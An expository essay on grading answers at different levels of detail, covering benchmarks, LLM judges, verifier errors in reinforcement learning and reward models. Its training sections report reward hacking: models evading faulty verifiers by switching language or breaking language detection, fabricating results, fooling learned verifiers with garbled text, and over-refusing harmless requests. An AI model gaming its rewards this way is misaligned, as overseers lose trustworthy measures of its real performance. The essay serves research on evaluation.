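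Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, replaced the single stored answer with a list ordered from fine to coarse. They call this approach GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels". The grader finds the finest entry that matches the model's answer. If that is entry number i, then:

- accuracy is 1, whichever entry it is
- informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where λ sets how quickly credit falls

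If nothing matches, both are 0. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. With λ = 1, the scores are:

| Answer | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Westcliff-on-Sea | 1 | 1.00 |
| Essex | 1 | 0.37 |
| England | 1 | 0.14 |
| Leeds | 0 | 0 |

If the grader matches answers correctly, this scoring method never gives a false answer more credit than a true one, whereas hierarchical F1 can rank a false species above a true but broad category.

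To make the lists, the researchers took an existing set of questions about people, places and works, looked up a short description of each entity in Wikidata, and had a language model write coarser answers. This produced 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. In a sample of 124 questions they checked by hand, every answer was true, but some lists were badly ordered or contained uninformative answers. One list puts "a public university" before "a public university in Utah", so the vaguer answer gets an informativeness score of 0.37 and the more precise one gets 0.14. Another includes "a music label" as an answer to which music label represents a singer. That answer rules out nothing, but it gets full accuracy and an informativeness score of 0.37.

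Informativeness also depends on the number of steps in the list, just as a score on a tree depends on the number of levels. If the language model had left out Essex, "England" would score 0.37 instead of 0.14. The grader can also misjudge an answer's level because it matches answers by shared words. One list contains "an American playwright" followed by "a playwright". Ignoring articles, the answer "playwright" has a word-overlap score of 0.67 with the finer entry, so a grader with a threshold below 0.67 would credit the model with knowing the nationality.

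Scoring answers by how similar in meaning they are to a single stored answer works no better here than it did for species names. Yona and colleagues tried this with BLEURT, a neural network that scores how close two texts are. Answers that matched the most specific entry averaged 0.83, correct but less specific answers averaged 0.28, and wrong answers averaged 0.26.

### Why accepting coarse answers changed little at first

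When Yona and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points. The models nearly always gave specific answers, even when they hadn't learned the specifics. ChatGPT did the same. When the researchers asked it several times when the professor Mark Bils was born, its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. The correct date is December 1, 1958, so all three answers were wrong, but they suggest that the model had learned the year.

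The researchers therefore also changed how the model produces its answer. Their method, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), has two steps:

1. Draw several answers from the model, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Ask a language model what the answers have in common, and return that. If they share nothing meaningful, return "I don't know".

For Bils, this gives "1958". With DRAG, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. Prompting the model to match its level of detail to its certainty also produced a much larger gain than standard decoding. So the rigid answer lists hid little of the models' knowledge as long as the models kept giving specific answers.

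DRAG seems to have made some answers less specific that the smaller model would otherwise have got exactly right. The model's wrong answers fell from 50% to about 36%, while its correct but coarse answers rose from 5% to 20%, and it declined to answer 7% of the questions. That leaves about 37% for answers that were both correct and fully specific, down from about 45%.

Yona and colleagues report that average informativeness still rose. By these rounded figures, it could have risen only if a coarse answer is worth at least about half as much as a specific one. With λ = 1, a coarse answer is worth at most 0.37, so informativeness would have fallen slightly. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how strongly someone prefers a vague correct answer to a specific wrong one.

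### Can one measure how coarse an answer is?

GRANOLA needs a list of answers for every question, whereas *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) estimates how coarse a text is from the text alone. It uses embeddings from a network, trained on WordNet's hierarchy, that places general concepts near the centre of a space and specific ones farther out. A second model, trained on the GRANOLA lists, combines a phrase's distance from the centre with its relations to 999 fixed reference phrases. The resulting score is a percentile relative to about 119,000 WordNet nouns, and coarser phrases score higher. For longer texts, the method averages the scores of the phrases.

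"Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in California" scores 40, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. On test questions from GRANOLA, the method correctly ordered 89% of pairs from the same list and 84% of pairs from the whole test set. The second task is harder because it can require comparing different kinds of things, such as a skateboarder and California. Ranking by word count did no better than chance.

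Ellinger and colleagues then ran open-weight models from 0.6 billion parameters up to DeepSeek V3.2 on 16,689 questions from four benchmarks. A small language model graded the answers. The average scores were:

| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Model's answer | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| Difference | 10.2 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

The researchers call the difference between the model's answer and the stored one the granularity gap. It is about twice as large for wrong answers as for correct ones. The gap predicts failure with an AUC of 0.62, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen correct one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

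That is a weak signal, and it doesn't show that graders rejected answers for being coarse. The wrong answers were slightly finer than the correct ones (66.0 against 69.6). The gap is larger for wrong answers because the stored answers to those questions are much finer. The simplest explanation is that questions with very specific answers are harder. Pooling the benchmarks may also account for some of the effect, since they differ in difficulty for other reasons. On average, the models got 5% of the questions right on the benchmark with the finest stored answers, which tests for obscure facts, and 43% on the one with the coarsest, TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

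The finding that wrong answers are more specific than correct ones fits the PaLM 2 results. Uncertain models tend to keep giving detailed answers when they could give broader ones that are more likely to be correct.

### What do factual benchmarks tell their graders?

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to *HalluLens* (2025), each question must have a single answer that evidence supports and that doesn't change over time. These criteria exclude many ambiguous questions, but they don't specify how detailed the answer should be. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the benchmark and cut it to 1,000 questions. Some questions asked for a month and year, or for a full date, but the stored answer was too specific or not specific enough, so they corrected it.

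They also changed how the grader treats numbers. The original instructions required an answer to match the stored answer to its last significant figure. The new version stores an acceptable range with each number. Small counts must match exactly, while medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1% and those above roughly 10,000 get about 5%. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4.

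Accepting any number within a range allows small errors as well as coarser answers. The stored number of UN volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the range runs from 8,199 to 8,365. "About 8,300" would be a true, coarser answer, but the grader also accepts "8,333", which is as specific as the stored number and contradicts it. Another question asks for "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, yet its range is more than 200,000 wide. The ranges make some sense because sources often differ slightly.

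The grade for an incomplete answer depends a lot on whether the answer acknowledges what is missing. When the question asks for the names of Obama's children, the grader must mark "Malia" as incorrect, but an answer that gives Malia as one of the two and expresses uncertainty about the other is graded "not attempted". This is defensible because people normally take a bare list to be complete, so "Malia" alone suggests that there is only one child. For a paper with about 120,000 citations, "more than 50k" also counts as not attempted, although it is true.

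These instructions allow extra detail as long as it doesn't contradict the stored answer, so a grader following them can accept a wrong answer. If the stored answer for Bils were "1958", the grader should accept "March 22, 1958", even though that date is wrong.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, present a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It has a separate verdict, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unanswered questions, the main score is

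100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

A partially correct answer therefore counts for nothing, like no answer, while a wrong one costs a point.

Many of the questions specify how detailed the answer must be. One asks for the heating value of coal coke "to one decimal place", and the stored answer is 24.8. The grader marks an answer of "25" as partially correct, which is fair because the question specified the precision.

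But the grader's instructions are inconsistent about detail:

- For a company that earned "100 million", the answer "100.2 million" is correct. For a profit of "28" million, "28.1 million" is only partially correct, because it gives more detail than required.
- For a height of "1.73 m", the answer "1.75" is correct, although the instructions demand accuracy to the last significant figure.
- For version "1.5.0" of a software library, "1.5" is incorrect. The explanation calls it "correct but incomplete", which sounds like the definition of a partially correct answer.

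The last verdict follows from a separate rule that version numbers must match exactly, and the question had specified a three-part number. Still, the model loses a point, and it would have lost none under the partial verdict. Jackson and colleagues found that scores barely changed when they repeated the test ten times, but a grader that applied a bad rule consistently would also give stable scores. How much these rules affect the scores is unknown. The effect may be small, since most questions ask for a short answer in a stated format.

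### Can a language model judge if two answers match?

Both benchmarks use a language model to judge answers. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this approach in 2023 by showing a model the question, the stored answer and the candidate answer, and asking whether the candidate was correct. They didn't tell it how detailed an answer should be. Of the 493 correct answers that string matching had missed, InstructGPT rejected 149 and GPT-4 rejected 137. The models accepted most of the answers that differed in wording or granularity, but did much worse where the stored list was incomplete or the stored answer was wrong, probably because they relied on the stored answers.

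The judges also accepted false answers. Among the answers that InstructGPT gave without example questions, people marked 86 as wrong, and 47 of these contained claims that the evidence didn't support. GPT-4 accepted 9 of the 47, while the InstructGPT judge accepted 30, which was enough to change a ranking. That judge put the version without examples 9 points ahead of the version with examples, but people put that version 4 points behind.

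Both judges are long obsolete, so their error rates say little about current ones.

For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues had the judge grade each response ten times with a high degree of randomness, then read the responses with the most divided verdicts. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The stored answer is 200, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. The question doesn't say how precise the answer has to be, so even a better judge couldn't determine whether 180 is close enough until somebody decides how much error to allow.

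This kind of test shows where a judge is unstable, but not where it is consistently wrong, so comparison with people is still necessary. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge because it agreed with manual grading better than three other models did, including the stronger GPT-5. People aren't a perfect standard either, since the two annotators in the 2023 study disagreed on some answers, mostly because of ambiguous questions, lists, and facts that change over time.

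### The case for strict grading

The best argument for rejecting coarse answers is that they are hard to get wrong. If half the people in a test were born in the United States, a program that always answered "the United States" would have a GRANOLA accuracy of 50% without knowing anything about them. Informativeness is a better measure here, because the program would score only 0.07 if the country were the third entry on each list and λ = 1.

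Guessing could also explain one of GRANOLA's results. Ordinary accuracy fell steeply for people and things with few Wikipedia page views, but it levelled off when models used DRAG and coarse answers counted as correct. Yona and colleagues conclude that models know about even very rare entities, only in less detail, but acknowledge that a model could guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name. An obscure person's country is as easy to guess from their name as a famous person's, so guessing from names would produce the same levelling-off.

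One could test this by asking where invented people with similar names were born. If the model answers "Russia" for them as readily as for real people, its correct answers about real people are poor evidence of knowledge. Those answers would still be correct, and a good guess is useful to somebody who only needs the country, but an examiner wants to know whether the model had any information about the person.

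But strict grading also rewards guessing. Suppose a model is certain that Fiona Lewis was born in Essex and has a hunch about the town. Whether it should guess the town depends on the scoring rule, as with the species of spruce. The table assumes that graders follow their instructions as written when they grade the answer "Essex".

| Scoring rule | What "Essex" gets | Guessing the town pays if the model is |
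|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | at all likely to be right |
| GRANOLA accuracy | 1 | never sure enough, short of certainty |
| GRANOLA informativeness, λ = 1 | 0.37 | more than 37% sure |
| AA-Omniscience index | 0 | more than 50% sure |
| SimpleQA Verified F1 | "not attempted" | more than half its current F1 sure |

The last row follows from how the benchmark calculates F1, which is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct answers, a attempts and N questions, F1 equals 2c / (N + a). One more attempt raises the expected score if its chance of being correct is above c / (N + a), which is half of F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an F1 of 55.6, so a guess raises its expected score if the chance of being correct is above about 28%.

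Exact match is therefore the worst of these rules for getting models to say only what they know, and training on it would encourage specific guesses. The AA-Omniscience index discourages such guesses much more strongly. But it scores a model that knows only the county no higher than one that knows nothing, so partial knowledge shows up only in the number of partially correct answers, if the benchmark publishes it.

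Yona and colleagues also mention varying the question instead of the accepted answers. A benchmark could ask in what year Mark Bils was born and, separately, on what day, and grade both strictly. A model that knows only the year would pass the first and fail the second, and no grader would have to decide how much credit to give "1958". The broader question is still easier to guess. This matters little for a year of birth, because dozens of years are plausible, but for a country the benchmark should also report how often a guess from the name alone would be right.

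## What does a model learn when the reference answer becomes its reward?

A false rejection lowers a model's score on a benchmark, but during training it can change the model itself. Developers now train many models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model answers the same question several times, a verifier checks each answer, and training shifts the model towards the answers the verifier accepts. Unlike a reward model trained on people's preferences, the verifier compares each answer with a stored reference answer.

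The effect of a false rejection depends on whether the model can earn the reward without making a false statement. If the verifier rejected only the wording, the model usually learns the accepted wording, and the main drawback is slower training. But if the verifier rejects a true answer for being too broad, and the model can't reliably produce the narrower one, it can earn a reward only by guessing. In the clearest experiment, rewarding only answers at the label's level of detail raised the share of wrong answers from 15.4% to 21.5%. Rewards that also gave credit for broader answers avoided most or all of the increase.

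### How a verdict changes the model

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of answers to one question, called rollouts, and the verifier gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model names the bicycle in the street photo eight times:

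| Answer | Times given | Advantage if only "bicycle" is accepted | Advantage if "bike" is accepted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | 2 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| bike | 4 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| motorcycle | 2 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

The strict verifier penalizes "bike" exactly as much as "motorcycle". It also penalizes "motorcycle", the real mistake, only a third as much as the tolerant verifier does.

If none of the eight answers had been "bicycle", the strict verifier would have given every answer a reward of 0. All the advantages would then have been 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the photo. So a false rejection makes a correct answer less likely only when the verifier accepts another answer in the group.

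### How many correct answers do verifiers reject?

Most of the measurements come from mathematics. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small reasoning model answer each of about 250,000 problems four times. A widely used rule-based verifier rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models rechecked these and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 themselves and found one mistake.

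This figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all the model's responses, as the paper's abstract says. The model gave about a million answers, four for each of 250,000 problems, so the verifier rejected roughly a tenth of the correct ones, or more if many answers failed the format check.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found a similar rate on 8,000 answers from several models. Over 99% of the answers that rule-based verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of problems. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with complicated answers. On general science questions, one of the verifiers accepted only 47% of correct answers.

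*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that verifiers accept 35% to 58% of correct science answers. It takes that range from Huang and colleagues and the 38.5% from Xu and colleagues, so it doesn't add a second measurement of either.

A third approach tests the verifier without any model. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection of a rewrite is an error. Four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs tested.

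For one of those settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false rejections. That figure depends heavily on the choice of tests, because half of the rewrites for that setting changed only whitespace or punctuation. The verifier rejected rewritten sets about as often as it rejected those rewrites (37.5% against 37.2%), but Xin tested only 634 sets. A model that often answers with sets would therefore encounter a different mix of errors.

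### Are these differences of notation or of ontology?

Nearly all of these false rejections come from differences of notation. Xin's audit could find only this kind because it searched only with rewrites that keep the meaning. Xu and colleagues sorted the false rejections of real answers into seven classes with 31 types. The largest class was language, such as extra words around a number, followed by formatting and then notation, such as "k < −5" in place of an interval.

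A few of the types could include differences in level of detail. One covers rounding, such as when the reference is 1.27% and the model answers 1.3%. Another covers exact and approximate values, and a third combines wording with level of detail. The model's answer can also be more precise than the reference. For a problem about two people sharing a job, the stored answer is 6.46 days, and the verifier rejected the exact value, 84/13.

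The paper shows the share of each class only in a chart, so any estimate of what remains is rough. Kamalloo and colleagues checked answers to ordinary factual questions and found that 15% of the correct answers that string matching had missed differed from the reference in level of detail. The share is probably smaller in mathematics, where most answers have no useful broader version. If 15% is the upper limit, differences in level of detail account for at most 13,000 of the 87,000 false rejections, or about 6% of everything the verifier rejected. True differences of ontology must be even rarer. None of the types that Xu and colleagues name describes an answer that divides the subject matter differently.

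These proportions don't carry over to images. When Qwen2.5-VL named aircraft and cars without special instructions, 74.5% of its answers were true but generic. A verifier that requires the exact aircraft or car model would reject all of them, and adding synonyms or formatting rules wouldn't help.

Some developers train image models this way. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which, during the first stage, the model gets the accuracy reward only if its answer exactly matches the name of the most specific category.

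### Why random errors mostly slow training

Suppose a verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, and that its errors are otherwise random. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The model learns from the difference:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A verifier that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones has a J of 0.85, so the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers is 85% of what a perfect verifier would give. When J is positive, training favours correct answers on average. At 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 training favours wrong answers. The formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the updates.

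Experiments only partly support this. In one described by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards had no errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was still 0.4.

### When do systematic errors delay, cap or collapse training?

A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as a word or a format. It differs from a random one because the model can learn to avoid the feature or to produce it. In May 2026, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always find the true answer. They trained two models with verifiers that had deliberate faults, then measured the share of new sums that each model got right:

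| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without that mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
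| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. The models stopped using the rejected format and then learned normally. They learned even when the verifier rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused errors in the language-detection software.

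The researchers conclude that random errors and systematic false rejections leave final performance about the same. That holds for Qwen, but OLMo ended 13.5 points lower with random rejections and 8.9 points lower with one of the format faults. Every run stopped after 500 steps, so longer training might have closed these gaps.

False acceptances did more damage because the models learned to produce them. With the 10% tolerance, nearly every answer earned a reward after about 50 steps, so there were almost no reward differences within a group to learn from. The models had improved until then, so their accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

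The effect of rewarding a word depended on what else came with it. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did the sum properly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text and made up the result. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a phrase's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would get from a perfect verifier. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if its conditional advantage was negative. If it was positive, accuracy levelled off below normal. Rare phrases with a negative value usually did no harm, because the models used them less and less.

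A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the trained model will perform. A verifier that accepted wrong numbers on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start of training than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo.

A wrong reference label is also a systematic error, but it is tied to the question. Nearly all the ImageNet photos labelled "black-footed ferret" show some other animal. A model trained with those labels as its reward would earn nothing for giving the right name and could learn the wrong one. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the wrong references came from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

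### How much does it help to repair false rejections?

Xu and colleagues also measured the effect of a real verifier's errors. They trained models on 5,000 difficult problems and used language models to recheck the verdicts. On average, the verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of the answers. Early in training, it rejected every answer to 50% of the problems, but according to the recheck, every answer was wrong for only 35%. The model could have learned from the other 15%, where the verifier had rejected correct answers.

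The cumulative share of problems with at least one false rejection rose to about half by the end of training, and the researchers suggest that the models were trying more varied formats. A cumulative share can't fall, so the rise doesn't show that the verifier was getting worse. The number of problems lost to false rejections shrank later in training, as one would expect if the models were learning the accepted formats.

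To correct the errors, the researchers trained TinyV, a small language model that rechecks answers the rule-based verifier rejects. Using it made each training step about 6% slower. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5% across four tests with TinyV and 51.8% without it.

Almost all of that gain came from one test, which the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard to verify. The score on that test rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while the average of the other three barely changed. The training problems were also known to cause false rejections, so the benefit from an ordinary training set is probably smaller.

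Huang and colleagues used the same arrangement with a different small model and gained 2.3 points in mathematics and 3.6 in general science. But when they trained this verifier to judge answers more accurately, it became easier to fool. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained found patterns that earned rewards for wrong answers, and its real performance fell below its apparent performance. In separate tests, empty characters and garbled text could fool verifiers of this kind, but those that output a verdict without written reasoning were much harder to fool. A more tolerant verifier can therefore limit the trained model's performance or make it collapse, where a stricter one would only have slowed learning.

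Most of this evidence comes from one family of models. According to Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why, but small gains on such a test are weak evidence of the verifier's quality.

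### What if the model doesn't know the finer answer?

In the arithmetic experiments, a model could always state the same correct number in an accepted form. But if a model can identify a tree only as a spruce and the label is "Norway spruce", rewording its answer won't make it match. Guessing the species carries no penalty, as with exact-match scoring on a benchmark.

*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, from March 2026, is the clearest test of what this does to a model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 photos of birds and tested it on other subjects. Their method, SpeciaRL, adjusts the reward to what the model can manage on each photo:

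1. The model gives ten answers.
2. A language model sorts each answer into one of the six ordered categories described earlier, from wrong up to more specific than the label.
3. The best category among the ten becomes the minimum for that photo. If the best is "more specific", the minimum is "specific".
4. Every answer that reaches the minimum earns 1, and the others earn 0. Wrong answers always earn 0.

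If the label is "golden-winged warbler" and the best of the ten answers is "warbler", then "warbler" earns the reward and "bird" does not. If no answer is better than "bird", then "bird" earns the reward. GRPO already generates these ten answers as rollouts, so the method requires no extra sampling.

The researchers compared this with several fixed rewards and with fine-tuning on written examples that end in the exact label. The table gives averages for photos of flowers, food and pets. Answers less specific than the label make up most of the rest.

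| Training | Wrong | Generic | Specific or more specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| Written examples | 19.3% | 6.0% | 66.8% |
| 1 for specific or more specific, otherwise 0 | 21.5% | 16.2% | 56.8% |
| The same, plus 0.75 for less specific | 16.4% | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| The same, plus 0.5 for generic | 12.6% | 17.7% | 64.7% |
| The same, plus 0.25 for abstaining | 16.5% | 11.5% | 65.3% |
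| SpeciaRL | 15.2% | 10.7% | 69.0% |

With the exact-level reward, the model gave specific answers more often but also made more errors. SpeciaRL produced the most specific answers and left the error rate almost unchanged on average, but the effect varied by subject. The error rate fell from 12.7% to 10.5% on flowers and from 20.4% to 16.1% on pets, but rose from 13.2% to 18.9% on food.

The fixed reward with half credit for generic answers led to the fewest errors, 12.6%, so an adaptive reward isn't necessary to prevent the increase. Adding a quarter credit for abstaining raised errors to 16.5%, even though neither version abstained in testing and there is no obvious reason why that credit should cause wrong answers. Some of the differences in the table may be variation between training runs, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs. The six-point rise with the exact-level reward is the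 safest result, because every reward that gave some credit to broader answers did better.

### Did the models learn about birds or learn to be specific?

They seem to have learned both. With the exact-level reward, errors on new photos of birds fell from 11.0% to 6.3%, slightly below SpeciaRL's 6.7%. The damage appeared on other subjects, where the model still tended to give specific names but had no new knowledge to support them.

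A smaller experiment suggests that the model learns to give specific answers before it learns to give correct ones. After training with SpeciaRL on only 100 bird photos, the model gave generic answers to 8.7% of new bird photos, but 33.5% of its answers were wrong. With 3,000 training photos, it gave no generic answers and was wrong 6.7% of the time.

SpeciaRL also learned to use scientific names, sometimes answering "Felis Catus" for a cat. The researchers suspect this comes from the bird photos, where scientific names had earned rewards. "Felis Catus" is no more informative than "cat", and the evaluation correctly counted it as generic when the label was a breed.

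On aircraft and cars, which have the most detailed labels, every trained version made more errors than the original model. The original was wrong 8.1% of the time, the fine-tuned version 14.3%, SpeciaRL 14.5% and the version with the exact-level reward 16.7%. All of the increase came from aircraft:

| Training | Wrong on aircraft | Wrong on cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Written examples | 20.2% | 8.4% |
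| Exact-level reward | 25.0% | 8.5% |
| SpeciaRL | 20.9% | 8.2% |

On cars, SpeciaRL mostly moved from generic answers to ones just short of the full label, which includes the make, model and year. On aircraft, it gave the exact model or something more specific 48.4% of the time, up from 6.7%, but its errors also rose by 14 points. Somebody cataloguing old photographs might accept that trade if a person checks the results, but it is a bad trade if people will act on the names unchecked.

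SpeciaRL's rule may encourage some of the guessing. Suppose the model knows the genus of a tree and has a 30% chance of guessing the species correctly. If the other nine of its ten answers are all "spruce", another "spruce" earns 1 and a guess earns 0.30 on average. But if the other nine are all independent guesses at the species, there is a 96% chance that at least one is right. A correct guess raises the minimum specificity needed for a reward, so "spruce" earns only 0.04 on average, while a guess still earns 0.30. The rule therefore favors a correct but broad answer over a guess only while the model rarely guesses.

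When a less specific answer earns a fixed reward of 0.75, guessing the species gives a higher expected reward only if the model is more than 75% sure of it, whatever the other answers are. This could be why one of the fixed rewards led to fewer errors than SpeciaRL, though variation between runs could also explain the difference.

### Can the judge's categories be trusted?

Language models assigned all of these categories. The researchers used different judges for training and testing, which reduces the risk that the results reflect answers tailored to one judge. They checked 100 of the test judge's decisions per dataset by hand before training, but don't report how often they agreed with it. The two judges chose the same category for 90% of the answers on flowers, food and pets, and for 92% on aircraft and cars. With that much disagreement, the difference between 15.2% and 15.4% wrong answers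 is meaningless, but the disagreement is unlikely to explain a rise from 6.7% to 25.0%.

When the researchers also changed 10% of the training judge's verdicts at random, errors rose only from 16.2% to 16.9%. This suggests that random mistakes do little harm, but a judge that consistently misclassified one kind of answer could do more, as the arithmetic experiments showed.

The judge's instructions classify any answer with several options, such as "robin or cardinal", as wrong. A model that has narrowed a bird down to two species gets no reward for naming both, even if one is right. It has to either guess one or give a broader name, which may cover dozens of species.

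### Can credit for broad answers teach vagueness?

In the SpeciaRL experiments, adding half credit for generic answers to the fixed reward reduced wrong answers from 16.4% to 12.6% but raised generic ones from 10.4% to 17.7%. About half of the additional generic answers replaced errors, and the rest replaced more informative answers. The model was still much less vague than before training, when 39.4% of its answers were generic.

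The risk grows with the size of the credit. If every true answer earned 1, "object" would be the safest answer to any photo, and a model would gain nothing by naming a species it wasn't certain of. In the arithmetic experiments, when the verifier allowed a 10% tolerance, accuracy levelled off far below normal because exact answers earned no extra reward.

Refusing to answer is the extreme case. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that exploited a lopsided reward by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests too often. A reward that penalises errors much more than refusals encourages this behaviour, just as a reward for only the most specific answer encourages guessing.

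Partial credit avoids both extremes if each step towards the exact answer earns more. GRANOLA's informativeness score has this property, although it was designed for testing. *TaxonRL* (2026) instead trains a model to decide whether two photos show the same species, with separate rewards for the final decision and for correctly identifying intermediate features as it works from order to family to genus. A model that gets the family right but the species wrong can still learn from the part it got right. It can't earn the full reward by staying vague, but it also has to decide whether the species match, even when it can identify only the family.

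How much credit a broad answer should get depends on how much worse an error is than a vague answer. If "bird" earns half credit, guessing the species is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The SpeciaRL paper tested partial-credit rewards only on flowers, food and pets, so it isn't known whether half credit would also have prevented the extra errors on aircraft.

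## What happens when the people who supply preferences sort answers differently?

Many requests to a chatbot, such as one for advice or a poem, have no reference answer. Developers instead show raters two responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If one rater labels a refusal "safe" and another labels it "unhelpful", they will choose differently, even though both have applied their own categories correctly.

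A reward model that gives each response a single score can't record such a disagreement, so it treats divided raters as if they were indifferent or in mild agreement. Written rubrics can settle where a category ends, but a rubric is also a label scheme and can be wrong in the same way. Models that predict a range of scores find some of the cases where raters are divided. A developer still has to decide whose categories to use with any of these remedies.

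### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward model predicts the share of raters who will choose answer A over answer B by applying the logistic function to the difference in their scores, r(A) − r(B). A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantity that training minimises, which is the average of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over all recorded choices. If a share p of raters choose A, this average is smallest when the predicted share equals p, which makes the fitted difference ln(p / (1 − p)).

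| Raters comparing a refusal with an answer | Fitted difference | Same result as |
|---|---|---|
| Half prefer the refusal as "safe", half reject it as "unhelpful" | 0 | everyone is indifferent |
| 70% prefer it, 30% reject it | 0.85 | everyone mildly prefers it |
| 70% prefer it, and only the majority vote is kept | grows without limit | everyone is certain |

In practice, the other training examples keep the difference in the last row finite.

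A single score can sometimes be a reasonable summary of divided preferences. Suppose half the raters would score a refusal 2, partial help 1 and a full answer −2, while the other half would swap the scores of the refusal and the full answer. Partial help then wins 61% of its comparisons with either alternative, and the fitted model scores it 0.45 above both. The scores can therefore identify a compromise if somebody has written one for the raters to compare, but the small lead doesn't show that each group strongly rejects the other's favourite.

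The merged labels can also favour one side. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%. That is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the labels are mostly unrelated to the safety scorer's preferences rather than opposed to them. Agreement would also be near 50% if many of the pairs have nothing to do with safety.

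### Why do raters disagree?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual choices behind two datasets of 10,000 and 12,000 response pairs, with three to five raters per pair. Raters preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

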